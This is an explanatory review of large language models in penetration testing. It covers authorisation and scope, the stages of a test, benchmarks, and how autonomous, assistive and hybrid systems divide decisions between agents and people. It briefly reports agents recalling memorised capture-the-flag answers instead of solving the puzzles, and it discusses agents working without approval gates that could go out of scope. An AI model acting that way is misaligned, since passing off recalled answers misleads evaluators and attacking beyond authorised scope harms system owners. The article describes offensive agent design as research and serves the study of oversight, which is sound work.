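# Autonomous, assistive and hybrid architectures for penetration testing with large language models

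## What is a penetration test, and where does a language model come in?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Companies and governments pay for these tests so they can fix the weaknesses before an attacker uses them. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (Curtis and Eisty, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1960s and early 1970s. For most of its history, it has been slow, skilled manual work. Since 2023, researchers have been giving parts of that work, and sometimes all of it, to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A model may attack on its own, advise a human tester, or do one job among several in a larger system.

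The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2008, is a common reference for how a test should run. It defines penetration testing as mimicking real-world attacks, often against real systems holding real data. A test can damage a system or knock it offline, and NIST warns that even experienced testers can only reduce this risk.

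### Permission and scope

Penetration testers use the same tools and techniques as criminals, but they have permission, and that distinction is central to criminal law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who obtain certain kinds of information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access they have. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by using a computer to seek access they know is unauthorised.

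The owner's management gives permission before any testing starts. The central part of that permission is the scope, which is the set of systems and actions the owner has authorised. NIST advises listing the permitted systems by network address and also listing the forbidden ones, such as a payroll database that the organisation can't risk losing. A plan might allow password cracking but rule out creating or changing files. If part of the network is on another company's equipment, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The British government's guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, requires explicit consent from third-party suppliers and expects outside testers to agree to stop at once if they disrupt a service.

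Testers often work under a document called the rules of engagement. It sets out when they can work, whom to call, how to handle any data they collect, and what to do if they cause an accident or run into a real intruder. It also permits acts that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as attacking its servers. Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, describes covert tests, which senior management approves without the IT staff's knowledge.

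Testers can still be arrested despite all this paperwork. In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security firm Coalfire entered a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa, under a contract with the state's court administration. They set off an alarm, waited for the police, and produced a letter naming the officials who could vouch for them. The deputies seemed satisfied, but the county sheriff then arrived and arrested both testers. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) describes what went wrong. The contract barred forcing doors open, and the sheriff thought that working a latch with a tool counted as forcing. One official named in the letter didn't answer the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. Coalfire's chief executive later said that the state owned only some of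 what it had hired the firm to test, and the county owned the rest. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. Six years later, the defendants in the testers' lawsuit agreed to pay them $600,000, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, a statement by the testers' lawyer (Diaz, 2026).

Network tests raise the same difficulty as this test of a building. Whether the two men were in scope depended on the wording of a contract and on who owned the courthouse, and they couldn't have learned either by inspecting the door. Testers likewise can't tell from a network address whether its owner has consented. NIST tells them to check, before they begin, that every public address on their list belongs to the client.

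### How a test differs from a scan

People often confuse penetration tests with vulnerability scans, which are cheaper and much more common. A vulnerability scanner is a program that probes machines and compares their responses with signatures of known weaknesses. Some of the matches it reports are false positives, meaning the weakness is not real. In a penetration test, the tester tries to exploit the weakness, and a successful attempt confirms that it is real.

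Scanners also assess weaknesses one at a time. Several flaws that each look minor can combine into a serious vulnerability, and NIST recommends penetration testing as the more reliable way to find such combinations. Scanners also don't account for what a machine is used for. In NIST's example, a scanner might rate a file server that transmits passwords unencrypted as a moderate risk. If the server offers public files to anonymous visitors and uses no passwords, the actual risk might be considerably lower.

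### The stages, and which of them need judgement

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a full test into six stages. In reconnaissance, the tester gathers information about the target, such as which machines exist and what software they run. The tester then looks for weaknesses by comparing that software with databases of known flaws and with past experience. In exploitation, the tester uses a weakness to get in or to make the system do something it shouldn't. A first break-in often gives only an ordinary user's access, so the tester next tries to gain higher privileges, up to those of an administrator. With those privileges, the tester moves to other machines on the network, which practitioners call lateral movement. Finally, the tester writes a report that describes the weaknesses, rates their risk and explains how to fix them.

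In a real test, the tester keeps returning to earlier steps in this list. Each success reveals more of the network, and the tester uses that information to look for more weaknesses. NIST draws the process as a loop between discovery and attack.

Much of the work inside the loop is routine. Testers have long used software to find live machines and known flaws, and much of exploitation consists of trying things that don't work. The tester needs judgement to choose which of forty leads to follow, spot that two small flaws can be combined, tell whether the next step might crash a live system, or explain to a client how much a finding matters.

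Routine work and judgement are hard to separate, though. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, argue that penetration testing is often pattern-matching because corporate networks resemble one another. They cite an industry figure that over 90% of the largest thousand companies manage their users' accounts with the same Microsoft product, Active Directory. A tester who has seen one badly configured installation can recognise the next. Their argument rests partly on experience, since one of them worked as a professional tester for 13 years, and they admit that few empirical studies of testers' working habits exist. If they are right, some of what looks like expert intuition is recall, a task that suits a language model.

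### Automation before language models

Attempts to automate penetration testing are much older than language models. Testers already had scanners and scripted frameworks such as Metasploit, a library of ready-made attack programs that a person selects and launches. These tools automated individual tasks. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that the human analyst still did the thinking.

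Attack graphs went further by mapping the routes an intruder could take through a network, where each step opens up others. Software can build one from scan results, the network's layout and a database of known exploits, then search it for a path to something valuable. This can work well. He et al. cite ChainReactor, a 2024 planning program that uses no language model and found 16 chains of steps to higher privileges on real cloud machines. But a planner can only use the moves its designers have written down. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath say these systems struggled in unfamiliar environments because they relied on prepared databases and expert-built models.

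Reinforcement learning offered an alternative to hand-written rules. A program tries actions, receives a reward when they succeed, and gradually learns which ones work. The method dominated the academic literature for years. Of the 54 studies that Curtis and Eisty could classify, 42 used it, mostly to find good attack paths through a network. The resulting systems were narrow, and developers had to retrain them from scratch when a new type of attack appeared. Many also explored exhaustively, producing so much traffic that they could alert the defenders, whereas a human tester would have probed more quietly. Curtis and Eisty found one notable system in real-world use, the European Space Agency's PenBox, which handles only space systems.

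Expectations for AI were low as a result. In a study first released in 2021, which Happe and Cito cite, Mirsky and colleagues judged AI too immature to carry out attacks without human supervision and didn't expect that to change soon.

### What a language model adds

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write code and explain documents. It is useful in penetration testing because it can read the untidy text that a test produces, such as error messages, system logs or source code, and suggest what the text implies for security. Nobody has to translate the network into a formal model first, so a language model may work in situations that no designer foresaw. It can also make mistakes that a rule-based planner can't, such as proposing a command that doesn't exist.

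A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tool use (also called tool calling or function calling), in which the model outputs a structured request and ordinary software carries it out. An agent is a language model that chooses actions, has them executed through tools, reads the results and continues. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and control flow. In a simple case, the scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of machines it is allowed to test. The model requests a scan, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next step. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or the scaffold stops it.

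The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits how long a test can go on. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long test produces a lot of text, and a model that loses track of an early finding may repeat work or miss a connection. Happe and Cito report that typical windows grew from between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens in 2023 to between 64,000 and 128,000 in 2024, and that one Google model reached a million in February 2024. Even with a larger window, He and colleagues report, reasoning can still degrade as output accumulates, which is why so many scaffolds include some form of external memory or summary.

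### Where researchers test these systems

Researchers can't freely test an experimental attacker on other people's networks, so nearly all the evidence comes from artificial targets. He et al. sort these targets into three types.

The oldest are puzzles from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness, and contestants submit the flag to prove that they have solved the puzzle. Scoring is automatic, which makes the puzzles convenient for research; one collection, NYU CTF Bench, has 200. However, contestants know which target to attack and that it has a weakness, and nobody is defending it. Old puzzles also have published solutions, which may have been in a model's training text. CTFusion, a 2026 study, compared the same agent on a fixed set of puzzles and in live competitions, and identified 71 cases in which an agent had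 recalled a flag instead of working it out.

Known-vulnerability suites test agents on laboratory copies of real software with flaws listed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. CVE-Bench, for example, contains 40 flaws in web applications. Each flaw is packaged separately, so the agent rarely has to search a network for a target or chain several weaknesses together. Some suites also give the agent a description of the flaw, which can determine whether it succeeds. In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues on 15 vulnerabilities, GPT-4 exploited 87% with the description and 7% without it. GPT-4 and its scores are long out of date, but the gap is a reason for caution about any result where the agent knew what to look for.

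Multi-machine networks come closest to a real penetration test. The agent has to find which machines are vulnerable and move between them, sometimes getting past defences such as a firewall that filters web traffic. These networks are laborious to build, so each benchmark has few tasks (PACEbench has 32), and small differences between two systems' scores mean little.

Even a good laboratory network lacks most of what NIST's planning advice covers. It has no customers whose service a test could interrupt, no supplier's servers nearby, and no client who has to understand the report. Most benchmarks record only whether the agent completed the task, so you can't tell from the score whether it went outside its scope along the way. In the survey's full table, only six of the 81 papers are labelled as having a live target. One of those six is ChainReactor, and another attacked a honeypot, a decoy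 machine meant to attract intruders.

The field is growing quickly. A survey by He and colleagues found 2 papers from 2023, 13 from 2024, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Of these 81 papers, 19 build benchmarks. The largest group proposes general-purpose testing systems, with 36 papers according to the survey's text and 34 according to its table. A review by Curtis and Eisty, which appeared seven months earlier, found only four studies that used language models. Much of the difference is probably because Curtis and Eisty accepted only peer-reviewed work, while about 42% of the papers in the later survey are preprints.

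## What distinguishes an autonomous attacker, an assistant and a hybrid?

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) proposes three roles for language models in penetration testing. Autonomous attackers generate and execute attack strategies with minimal human oversight. Augmented assistants recommend commands, speed up a tester's workflow or help plan scenarios, while security experts supervise them and make the critical decisions. Hybrid models are modular systems of several AI components, each with a job such as reasoning, writing commands or interpreting output. They are meant to combine the adaptability of a general-purpose model with the reliability of specialised components.

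Their examples show how broad the roles are. They list HackSynth, which runs multi-stage attacks and adapts to the target's responses, as an autonomous attacker. The assistants include PassGPT, a model that helps testers guess passwords, and a use of ChatGPT to draw attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible ways into a system. The hybrids include PentestGPT, AutoAttacker, PenHeal, Incalmo and HPTSA, all research systems from 2023 to 2025.

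### Two questions in one classification

Autonomous attackers and assistants differ in how much a person decides. A system counts as a hybrid because of how many parts it has, regardless of how much a person decides, so a hybrid can also be an autonomous attacker or an assistant.

This happens with Huang and colleagues' own examples. In *The rise and rise of LLM-powered PenTesting systems*, Al-Sinani, Mitchell and Al-Hosni survey 28 systems from late 2022 to early 2026 and rate autonomy separately from architecture. They rate PentestGPT as human-driven, PenHeal and HPTSA as semi-autonomous, and AutoAttacker and Incalmo as fully autonomous, while Huang and colleagues call them all hybrids. Of the 24 systems Al-Sinani and colleagues rate for autonomy, only five are "fully autonomous" without qualification, and all five have several components. If these ratings are right, a hybrid can't be a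 halfway point between an attacker and an assistant, because the most autonomous systems in the survey are all hybrids.

Al-Sinani and Mitchell's ratings need to be read with some care. They list PentestGPT's architecture as single, although it has three modules that each run a separate model session. They rate Incalmo as fully autonomous in their table, but write in the text that none of the near end-to-end systems, including Incalmo, achieves full autonomy in realistic settings. They also developed several of the systems in the survey, and gave all of those the top rating for safety controls.

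A system's label may also be a poor guide to how much human help it needs. Huang and colleagues rebuilt AutoAttacker and PenHeal from their published descriptions and counted how often a person had to step in. Across seven kinds of task, the "fully autonomous" AutoAttacker needed intervention 49 times and the "semi-autonomous" PenHeal five times.

Other researchers treat architecture and autonomy as separate questions. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated testing systems, considers the choice between one agent and several as a separate design question. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) distinguishes an agent's architecture from its degree of autonomy, which ranges from assisted through augmented to fully autonomous. It uses "hybrid" for an agent that mixes several architectural styles, so the term has no settled meaning.

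Chemists who build laboratory agents have the same problem. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) describes planning, memory and coordination between agents as "orthogonal to the autonomy levels", and proposes measuring human involvement as the number of points where the system must wait for a person, divided by the number of consequential decisions in the whole workflow. If a penetration test involves 20 such decisions and a person must approve five of them, the rate is 0.25, regardless of how many models the system contains. The weakness of this measure is that approving a harmless scan counts as much as approving an attack that might crash a payroll server.

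The terms are clearest when "autonomous" and "assistant" describe who controls the work and "hybrid" describes how the system is built. An autonomous system chooses and executes its steps without a person acting or approving in between, while an assistant advises or drafts and a person decides what to do. A hybrid divides the work among specialised components, which may include other models, ordinary code and people.

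### Six levels adapted from driving

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, puts systems on a single scale adapted from the engineering body SAE's levels of driving automation. Those levels run from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car needs no steering wheel. In his version, a system's level depends on which of four jobs it can do by itself: planning, scanning, exploiting weaknesses, and mitigating them by applying countermeasures.

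| Level | Jobs the system does itself | What a person still does | Example in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No tools | None | Everything, without any software | None in practice, since even a terminal is a tool |
| 1: Manual tools | None | Makes every decision | Metasploit |
| 2: LLM-assisted | Planning | Supervises and executes every action | PentestGPT |
| 3: Semi-automated | Planning, scanning, exploiting | Handles edge cases, validation and mitigation | AutoPT, VulnBot |
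| 4: Cybersecurity AIs | All four, in some settings | Oversees | CAI |
| 5: Autonomous | All four, in all conditions | Nothing | None |

The scale draws on a distinction between automated and autonomous systems that Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, brings from his field. An automated system executes predefined tasks without human intervention, while an autonomous system perceives its surroundings, reasons about uncertainty and adapts to situations its designers never programmed. A factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times is automated, and so is a vulnerability scanner that crawls a website overnight. An AI agent comes closer to autonomy because it can decide which parts of the website look promising, write attacks for them and interpret the results.

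Mayoral-Vilches thinks that confusing automated tools with autonomous ones is dangerous. A company that buys an "autonomous" tool may cut back on human oversight, and if the tool is only automated, nobody may be watching when it encounters a situation it wasn't programmed to handle.

The distinction is useful, but the scale has a version of the problem in Huang and colleagues' roles. In the list of jobs, Level 4 differs from Level 3 by including mitigation, which adds work but not independence. A system that breaks into a network with no help but fixes nothing would stay at Level 3, below a system that suggests fixes under close supervision. Levels 4 and 5 cover the same four jobs and differ in the range of conditions and in whether anyone oversees the work.

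*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to grade autonomy, which are by how well the agent performs tasks, by the agent's role towards its user, or by the user's role towards the agent. Mayoral-Vilches originally graded autonomy mostly by tasks. A later guide, *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), restates the levels mainly by what people oversee. At Level 2, people validate results and approve actions. At Level 3, they step in for edge cases and strategic decisions, and at Level 4 they give strategic guidance and handle exceptions. A level number is therefore ambiguous unless the version is given. Level 1 changes most, from a person using ordinary tools such as Metasploit to AI that helps with chores such as filtering alerts.

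Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest in how systems are rated on the scale. He works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, an open-source framework for building security agents. Commercial use of CAI requires a licence. *CAI Fluency* lists XBOW, whose claims he criticises, among the closed-source alternatives to CAI. But he calls CAI semi-autonomous and puts both systems at Levels 3 to 4.

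Those placements date from June 2025, and some no longer fit. PentestGPT now has a legacy version, in which a person runs the commands, and an autonomous version documented in July 2026. Level 2 describes only the legacy version. Lovelace (2026) tested the two side by side in *Big Enough to Break Out*. AutoPT's placement is also disputable, because Al-Sinani and colleagues rate it as fully autonomous and Mayoral-Vilches rates it as semi-automated.

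### Does it count if people check the reports?

The company XBOW built an AI penetration tester that topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which organisations reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. XBOW described the tester as fully autonomous, requiring no human input. In the same account, the company said the findings were fully automated but that its security team reviewed them before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

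Mayoral-Vilches argues that this review rules out full autonomy, because an autonomous system must handle unforeseen situations without mandatory stops for a person. He considers anyone who can veto the output part of the system's decision-making, even when the veto comes long after the attack. He also doesn't think XBOW's automated checks show that it is autonomous, because he sees them as scripted tests that reduce false positives but can't settle a new kind of edge case.

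The timing of the review is a good reason to count XBOW's agents as autonomous. A reviewer opens the report only after the agents have finished with that weakness, and chooses none of their steps. Without the reviewers, the agents could have done exactly the same things to the same targets, and only the reports HackerOne received would have differed. By XBOW's account, the review also existed to satisfy a platform's rule, which doesn't show that the agents needed help. Security firms review human testers' reports too, without implying that those testers can't work alone.

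Mayoral-Vilches isn't entirely consistent on this point. He writes that a system that requires human clicks can reach Level 3 at most, yet he places XBOW, which requires human review, at Levels 3 to 4. His narrower claim, that this review rules out Level 5, is true by definition because Level 5 allows no human intervention under any conditions.

Reviewers can discard bad findings, so the accuracy of the reports that reached HackerOne reflects the work of both the agents and the reviewers. But the reviewers had no part in what the agents did to their targets.

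*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), an experiment on messaging agents, helps to show why the position of a check matters. In its "no autonomy" condition, an agent writes messages but needs the participant's approval or edits before it sends them. That label seems right because sending the message is the action that affects someone else, so a person who approves every message controls everything that matters. XBOW's arrangement looks similar, but the label seems wrong for it because the attack itself can do damage, and the report comes afterwards. The equivalent in a penetration test would be an approval gate before each attack, where the system must wait for a person's permission.

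People also helped XBOW choose its targets, which is part of a penetration tester's job. HackerOne's platform offered hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and CyberScoop reports that the company behind XBOW built extra infrastructure to help its system identify the valuable ones. Mayoral-Vilches also counts writing the system's prompts and building its tools as human involvement. That standard for autonomy seems too strict, since every program has programmers and no software could meet it.

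XBOW says on its current product page that no human drives the attack. The customer sets the scope, impact level and testing window. XBOW promises a review of the findings before the customer sees them, but doesn't specify whether a person or a program does the reviewing.

### Who decides what

The table shows who does each part of the work in five systems, which is more informative than a single label. It describes PentestGPT as Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed it in *PENTESTGPT*, and XBOW as it operated on HackerOne in 2025.

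| System | Sets the goal | Chooses the next step | Executes it | Judges the result | Releases the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Tester | Model recommends, tester can overrule | Tester | Model interprets, tester can correct | Tester |
| AutoAttacker | Researcher | Models | Software, on the models' instructions | Models | Nobody, as it writes no report |
| Incalmo | Researcher | Model, in broad terms such as "scan" | Specialised modules | Model, using a module that tracks the network's state | Nobody, as it writes no report |
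| CAI | User | Agents, under a person's supervision | Agents | Agents, then a person | User |
| XBOW | Company staff | Agents | Agents | Automated checks, then staff | Company staff |

A person sets the goal in all five systems, including the two that Al-Sinani and colleagues call fully autonomous. The systems differ most in who chooses and executes the steps, which is also what separates PentestGPT from the other four.

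AutoAttacker and XBOW look almost the same until someone has to judge the result. AutoAttacker then seems more independent, partly because it produces no report for a person to check or release. Its independence covers only part of a test. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) describes it as doing hands-on work without direct human input, mainly in the stages after a break-in. Laboratory systems in general may look more autonomous than commercial ones because they have no client waiting for a report.

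Deterministic code, which gives the same verdict on the same evidence every time, can judge findings in place of a person or a language model. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW attributes the system's success to this kind of check and advises against trusting a language model that reports a vulnerability. Mayoral-Vilches gives a slightly different account, in which XBOW sometimes has a second language model check the first one's result. In both accounts, XBOW is a hybrid in which the attack runs without a person but the agents don't make the final decision on whether they succeeded.

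### A person who only types

PentestGPT's row in the table applies when the tester uses active feedback, a feature Deng and colleagues built in to let users question the system's reasoning and revise its plan. In that case the tester is in charge and PentestGPT is an assistant.

In another arrangement, the tester only carries out the model's instructions. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard this way before they built PentestGPT. Certified penetration testers had to follow the models' instructions even when they saw a clear error, and report the results without adding comments of their own.

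Lovelace ran the legacy PentestGPT in the same way in 2026. The operator entered each command and returned the full output, including errors, but didn't select actions, correct the model or change the plan. According to Lovelace, the language model did the planning even though a person ran the commands.

Lovelace's experiment fits neither definition of control. The system wasn't autonomous, because a person acted at every step. But that person made no decisions and did a job that software does in other systems, so the system wasn't an assistant either. Mayoral-Vilches's Level 2 requires a human who actively supervises, and *CAI Fluency* gives PentestGPT as an example of a partnership in which the human makes the final decision.

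He et al. attribute this reliance on people to the text-only interfaces of early systems, which needed someone to run the commands and relay the results. Although the person was not added as a safeguard, they could still refuse a dangerous command, and a professional working on a client's network should. An experiment that forbids the person to intervene removes that protection. Its score measures how well the model plans, but is poor evidence of how much the model would help an expert who was free to disagree with it.

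Even a person who only carries out the model's instructions contributes some judgement. When a model gave instructions for the wrong version of a tool, Deng and colleagues' testers assessed whether they would have worked in an earlier version and adjusted them if necessary. The testers also used their expertise to operate graphical programs, and they wrote short summaries of images for the model. A person without their training might not have managed even these small interventions.

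### Roles that shift with the task

The two uses of PentestGPT involve the same software but differ in the instruction to the person at the keyboard, so the role can't be a fixed property of the program. After their experiments, Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, describing their three roles "not as fixed identities but as dynamic configurations" that depend on the task and on the agent's scaffold.

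In their revised account, a model may work autonomously on structured, low-risk tasks that need little memory of earlier steps, such as reconnaissance. Complex or risky work often calls for an assistant or a hybrid. They base this on their results, in which performance fell as tasks became more complex and people stepped in more often when the risk was high. Even hybrids went back to acting like assistants on tasks that needed continuous interaction with a live network. They also drew up a matrix that recommends how much human oversight to use for each combination of task and risk.

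The revision is an improvement because it allows one test to involve several roles. A system might scan a network alone, then wait for a person's decision. But the revision still offers "hybrid" as an alternative to "assistant" for dangerous work, even though adding components to a system doesn't put a person in charge of it.

Complexity and risk are different reasons for human oversight, and one may outlast the other. A complex task needs a person when the agent isn't good enough to do it alone. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are all old models, so fewer tasks probably need a person for this reason now. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes a long-term shift of this kind, in which the human expert goes from actor to operator and then to supervisor.

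Even a very capable agent may need oversight, because a client may not accept the risk of an attack knocking a live system offline. Malatji therefore ties the right degree of autonomy to an organisation's appetite for risk, its experience with security and the complexity of the task. This framework is conceptual, and Malatji hasn't tested it in live environments.

One agent in the messaging experiment, called "risk-contingent", sent messages by itself but stopped for approval when it detected potentially sensitive information. A penetration-testing agent could similarly scan freely and ask a person before any step that might cause damage. The protection would depend on how well the agent recognises dangerous steps, because it won't ask about one it misclassifies as routine.

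## How do assistants work, and what do they leave to the human tester?

The simplest assistant is an ordinary chatbot. In *AI-Augmented Ethical Hacking* (2024), testers who wanted administrator privileges on a practice machine asked ChatGPT for ideas. It recommended a standard program that looks for misconfigurations. The testers ran it and asked ChatGPT what one of the findings meant. When they needed another approach, they themselves remembered a well-known reference on the subject and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT never acted on the machine directly.

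Al-Sinani and colleagues group this work with two other early "LLM-as-advisor" systems, PentestGPT and a conceptual framework for using models in attack planning and reporting.

Chatbots struggle with long tests. Before building PentestGPT, Deng and colleagues analysed 195 trials of models working on their own. The most common cause of failure was losing track of earlier results (74 times), followed by incorrect commands (55). The models also tended to pursue whatever had come up most recently, so they could get stuck on one service and neglect better leads elsewhere.

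Deng and colleagues released PentestGPT as a preprint in August 2023 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. It runs on the same kind of model but adds a written record of the test's progress.

### Three sessions and a task tree

PentestGPT is modelled on a human team, in which a lead tester plans the work and junior testers carry out individual tasks without needing to know the whole plan. Its reasoning module plans the test, its generation module turns one task at a time into instructions, and its parsing module condenses long text, such as a scanner's output. Each module has its own session, so the details of one job don't crowd out those of another.

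The reasoning module keeps its plan in a task tree, an indented list of what the tester has tried and what is left to try. Formally, the tree is a pair (N, A), where N is a set of tasks, each with exactly one parent except the task at the top, and A gives each task's attributes, such as whether it has succeeded, failed or not yet started. For example, the task "test the web service" might contain a search for hidden pages that is under way and a login test that has not started. The tree is plain text, so a model can read and update it, and it is far shorter than a transcript of the whole test.

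A cycle begins when the tester pastes in text and labels it as tool output, web content, source code or what they want to do next. The parsing module shortens the text. The reasoning module updates the tree, then checks that only the lowest-level tasks have changed, because one result shouldn't rewrite the overall plan. If anything else has changed, the model has to redo the update. The reasoning module then lists the tasks that are ready, estimates which is most likely to lead to a break-in, and passes it to the generation module. That module opens a fresh session, breaks the task into steps, and writes a command for each step or describes what to click. The tester carries out the steps and pastes in the output.

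On one practice machine, the reasoning module had to choose between scanning a website and checking a remote-login service for known flaws. It chose the website on the grounds that web services are usually more vulnerable. A tester who doubts such a choice can question it through active feedback. This runs in a separate session with a copy of the tree, so the questions don't affect the plan. Deng and colleagues considered this human involvement vital because their checks on the tree couldn't catch every error.

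### How much the structure helped

Deng and colleagues evaluated PentestGPT on 13 machines from the training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub. They divided the machines' standard solutions into 182 subtasks, and three certified testers attempted the machines independently to check the division. With GPT-4, PentestGPT broke into six of the seven easy machines, two of the four medium ones and neither of the hard ones. It completed 138 subtasks, or 76%.

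| Model | Subtasks completed alone | Subtasks completed with PentestGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 50 | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 87 | 138 | 59% |

The abstract gives a much larger gain of 228.6%, but that figure compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 alone, so much of the gain comes from the better model. The survey by He and colleagues lists the 58.6% gain over GPT-4, which is a fairer measure of PentestGPT's structure. That figure is also uncertain, because another table in the PentestGPT paper shows GPT-4 alone completing 95 subtasks, which would reduce the gain to 45%.

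The task tree seems to have contributed most. When Deng and colleagues removed the reasoning module, completed subtasks fell from 138 to 74, fewer than GPT-4 completed alone. They think the remaining modules cluttered the conversation with extra text. The system completed 100 subtasks without the generation module and 115 without the parsing module.

The tree helped, for example, on a machine with a file server that accepted uploads from anyone and a website that displayed the same files. Breaking in required using both. GPT-4 alone found the upload weakness but never connected it to the website. PentestGPT switched between the two services, found that the files matched, and directed the tester to a successful break-in.

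The structure couldn't supply knowledge the model lacked, so PentestGPT still couldn't solve the hard machines. It also couldn't interpret images and had trouble writing complicated attack code. It missed some cues a person would have used, such as employees' names on a website that might help in guessing passwords.

Deng and colleagues also tested PentestGPT on ten machines that were then active on HackTheBox, making five attempts at each. It succeeded in 17 of the 50 attempts, and model fees totalled $131.50. The paper gives the number of machines solved as four, five and six in different places, but its results for individual machines show five. These scores are now out of date.

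### Four jobs for one person

A person using PentestGPT may do up to four jobs: relaying text, contributing expertise, judging results and holding authority over the test. Software has taken over some of these jobs much more fully than others, so the arguments about assistants are easier to follow if the jobs are considered separately.

Later systems, including the current PentestGPT from Deng and colleagues, have almost completely automated the relay's job of running commands and returning the output.

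With a weak model, though, an agent may need a human relay again. In *Open-Source Large Language Model Frameworks for Automated Penetration Testing*, Eritenko, Menshchikov and colleagues ran CAI with small models on their own server. CAI can act as an agent, but with these models it almost stopped running commands and instead gave the user advice, much of it wrong.

A tester helps by supplying knowledge the model lacks or by noticing that the model is wasting time. Al-Sinani and colleagues describe human hint injection, which inserts the tester's advice into the model's instructions. Software now does part of this job by making models review their own progress or consult reference material. How much is left for the tester depends on the model. When Eritenko and colleagues ran CAI with OpenAI's o4-mini, it solved most of their web security exercises but still needed occasional guidance. With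 DeepSeek v3, CAI lost track of the task sooner and needed help more often.

Someone also has to judge whether an attack worked and whether a reported weakness is real. In a contest, capturing a flag automatically confirms success, but much of a real test has no flag. Even automated judging may still involve a person. In *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to decide which steps of a task an agent had completed, but allowed manual corrections because models can make things up.

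Unlike the other three jobs, holding authority doesn't depend on skill. Al-Sinani and colleagues would let models help plan and write attacks, while people approve execution, enforce the scope and make any decision with serious consequences. An approval gate can enforce these decisions, but the right to approve has to come from the system's owner.

### What a hint is worth

In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) measured the value of expertise separately from the other jobs. They built 12 Linux machines, each with a single weakness that let an ordinary user become an administrator, and gave an autonomous agent up to 60 steps on each. In some runs, the agent received a one-line hint, written in advance to imitate a human tester working through a checklist. The hint typically named a general kind of weakness to look for. In other runs, the agent reflected after every command by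 rewriting a short summary of what it knew about the machine, often adding ideas for what to try next.

| Who attacked | No help | Reflection | Hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 | Not reported |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Professional tester | 9 of 12 | Not applicable | 11 of 12 | Not applicable |

For GPT-4-Turbo, reflection (a software technique) and hints (which imitate human advice) each raised the success rate from 33% to 66%, and together they raised it to 83%. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gained a great deal from hints but nothing from reflection, presumably because its summaries weren't good enough to help it. The professional, who had seven years' experience and about five minutes per machine, also solved two more machines with the hints. Because there were only 12 machines, each success changes the success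 rate by about eight percentage points, so small differences mean little.

The hints were better than most real advice would be, because each one pointed to a real weakness on the machine, and a couple named the exact file or folder. A human tester working through a checklist would have the model look for many weaknesses that weren't there. Happe and colleagues also tried hints that a model had derived from the output of an ordinary scanning tool, and with those hints, GPT-4-Turbo solved only five machines.

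A later experiment from the same group suggests why knowing where to look helps so much. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, raised the success rate of two small models from 8% to 67% by combining several techniques with guidance. Reflection contributed most. The models' main obstacle was finding the weakness, more than exploiting it, and a good hint largely tells them where it is.

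Gioacchini and colleagues found an even bigger effect from human assistance. Their autonomous agent solved 21% of 33 tasks, while a version that worked with a person solved 64%. The difference was greatest on the 11 tasks built around real, publicly known vulnerabilities, where the autonomous agent solved 9% and the assisted version solved 73%. The researchers attribute the improvement to splitting each task into smaller ones. But they had assembled the tasks and written a solution to each, whereas a tester on an unfamiliar network would have to choose the subtasks without a solution to work from. The agents also ran on 2024 models, which may have needed more help with planning than current models do.

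### Novices and experts

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examines how people behave with an assistant when they don't know the answer, which prepared hints don't show. The study took place during a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest on a university campus. The 17 puzzles were new, which ruled out recalled solutions. Forty-one contestants, nearly all students, took part in the study, and 38 left records of their conversations with an assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

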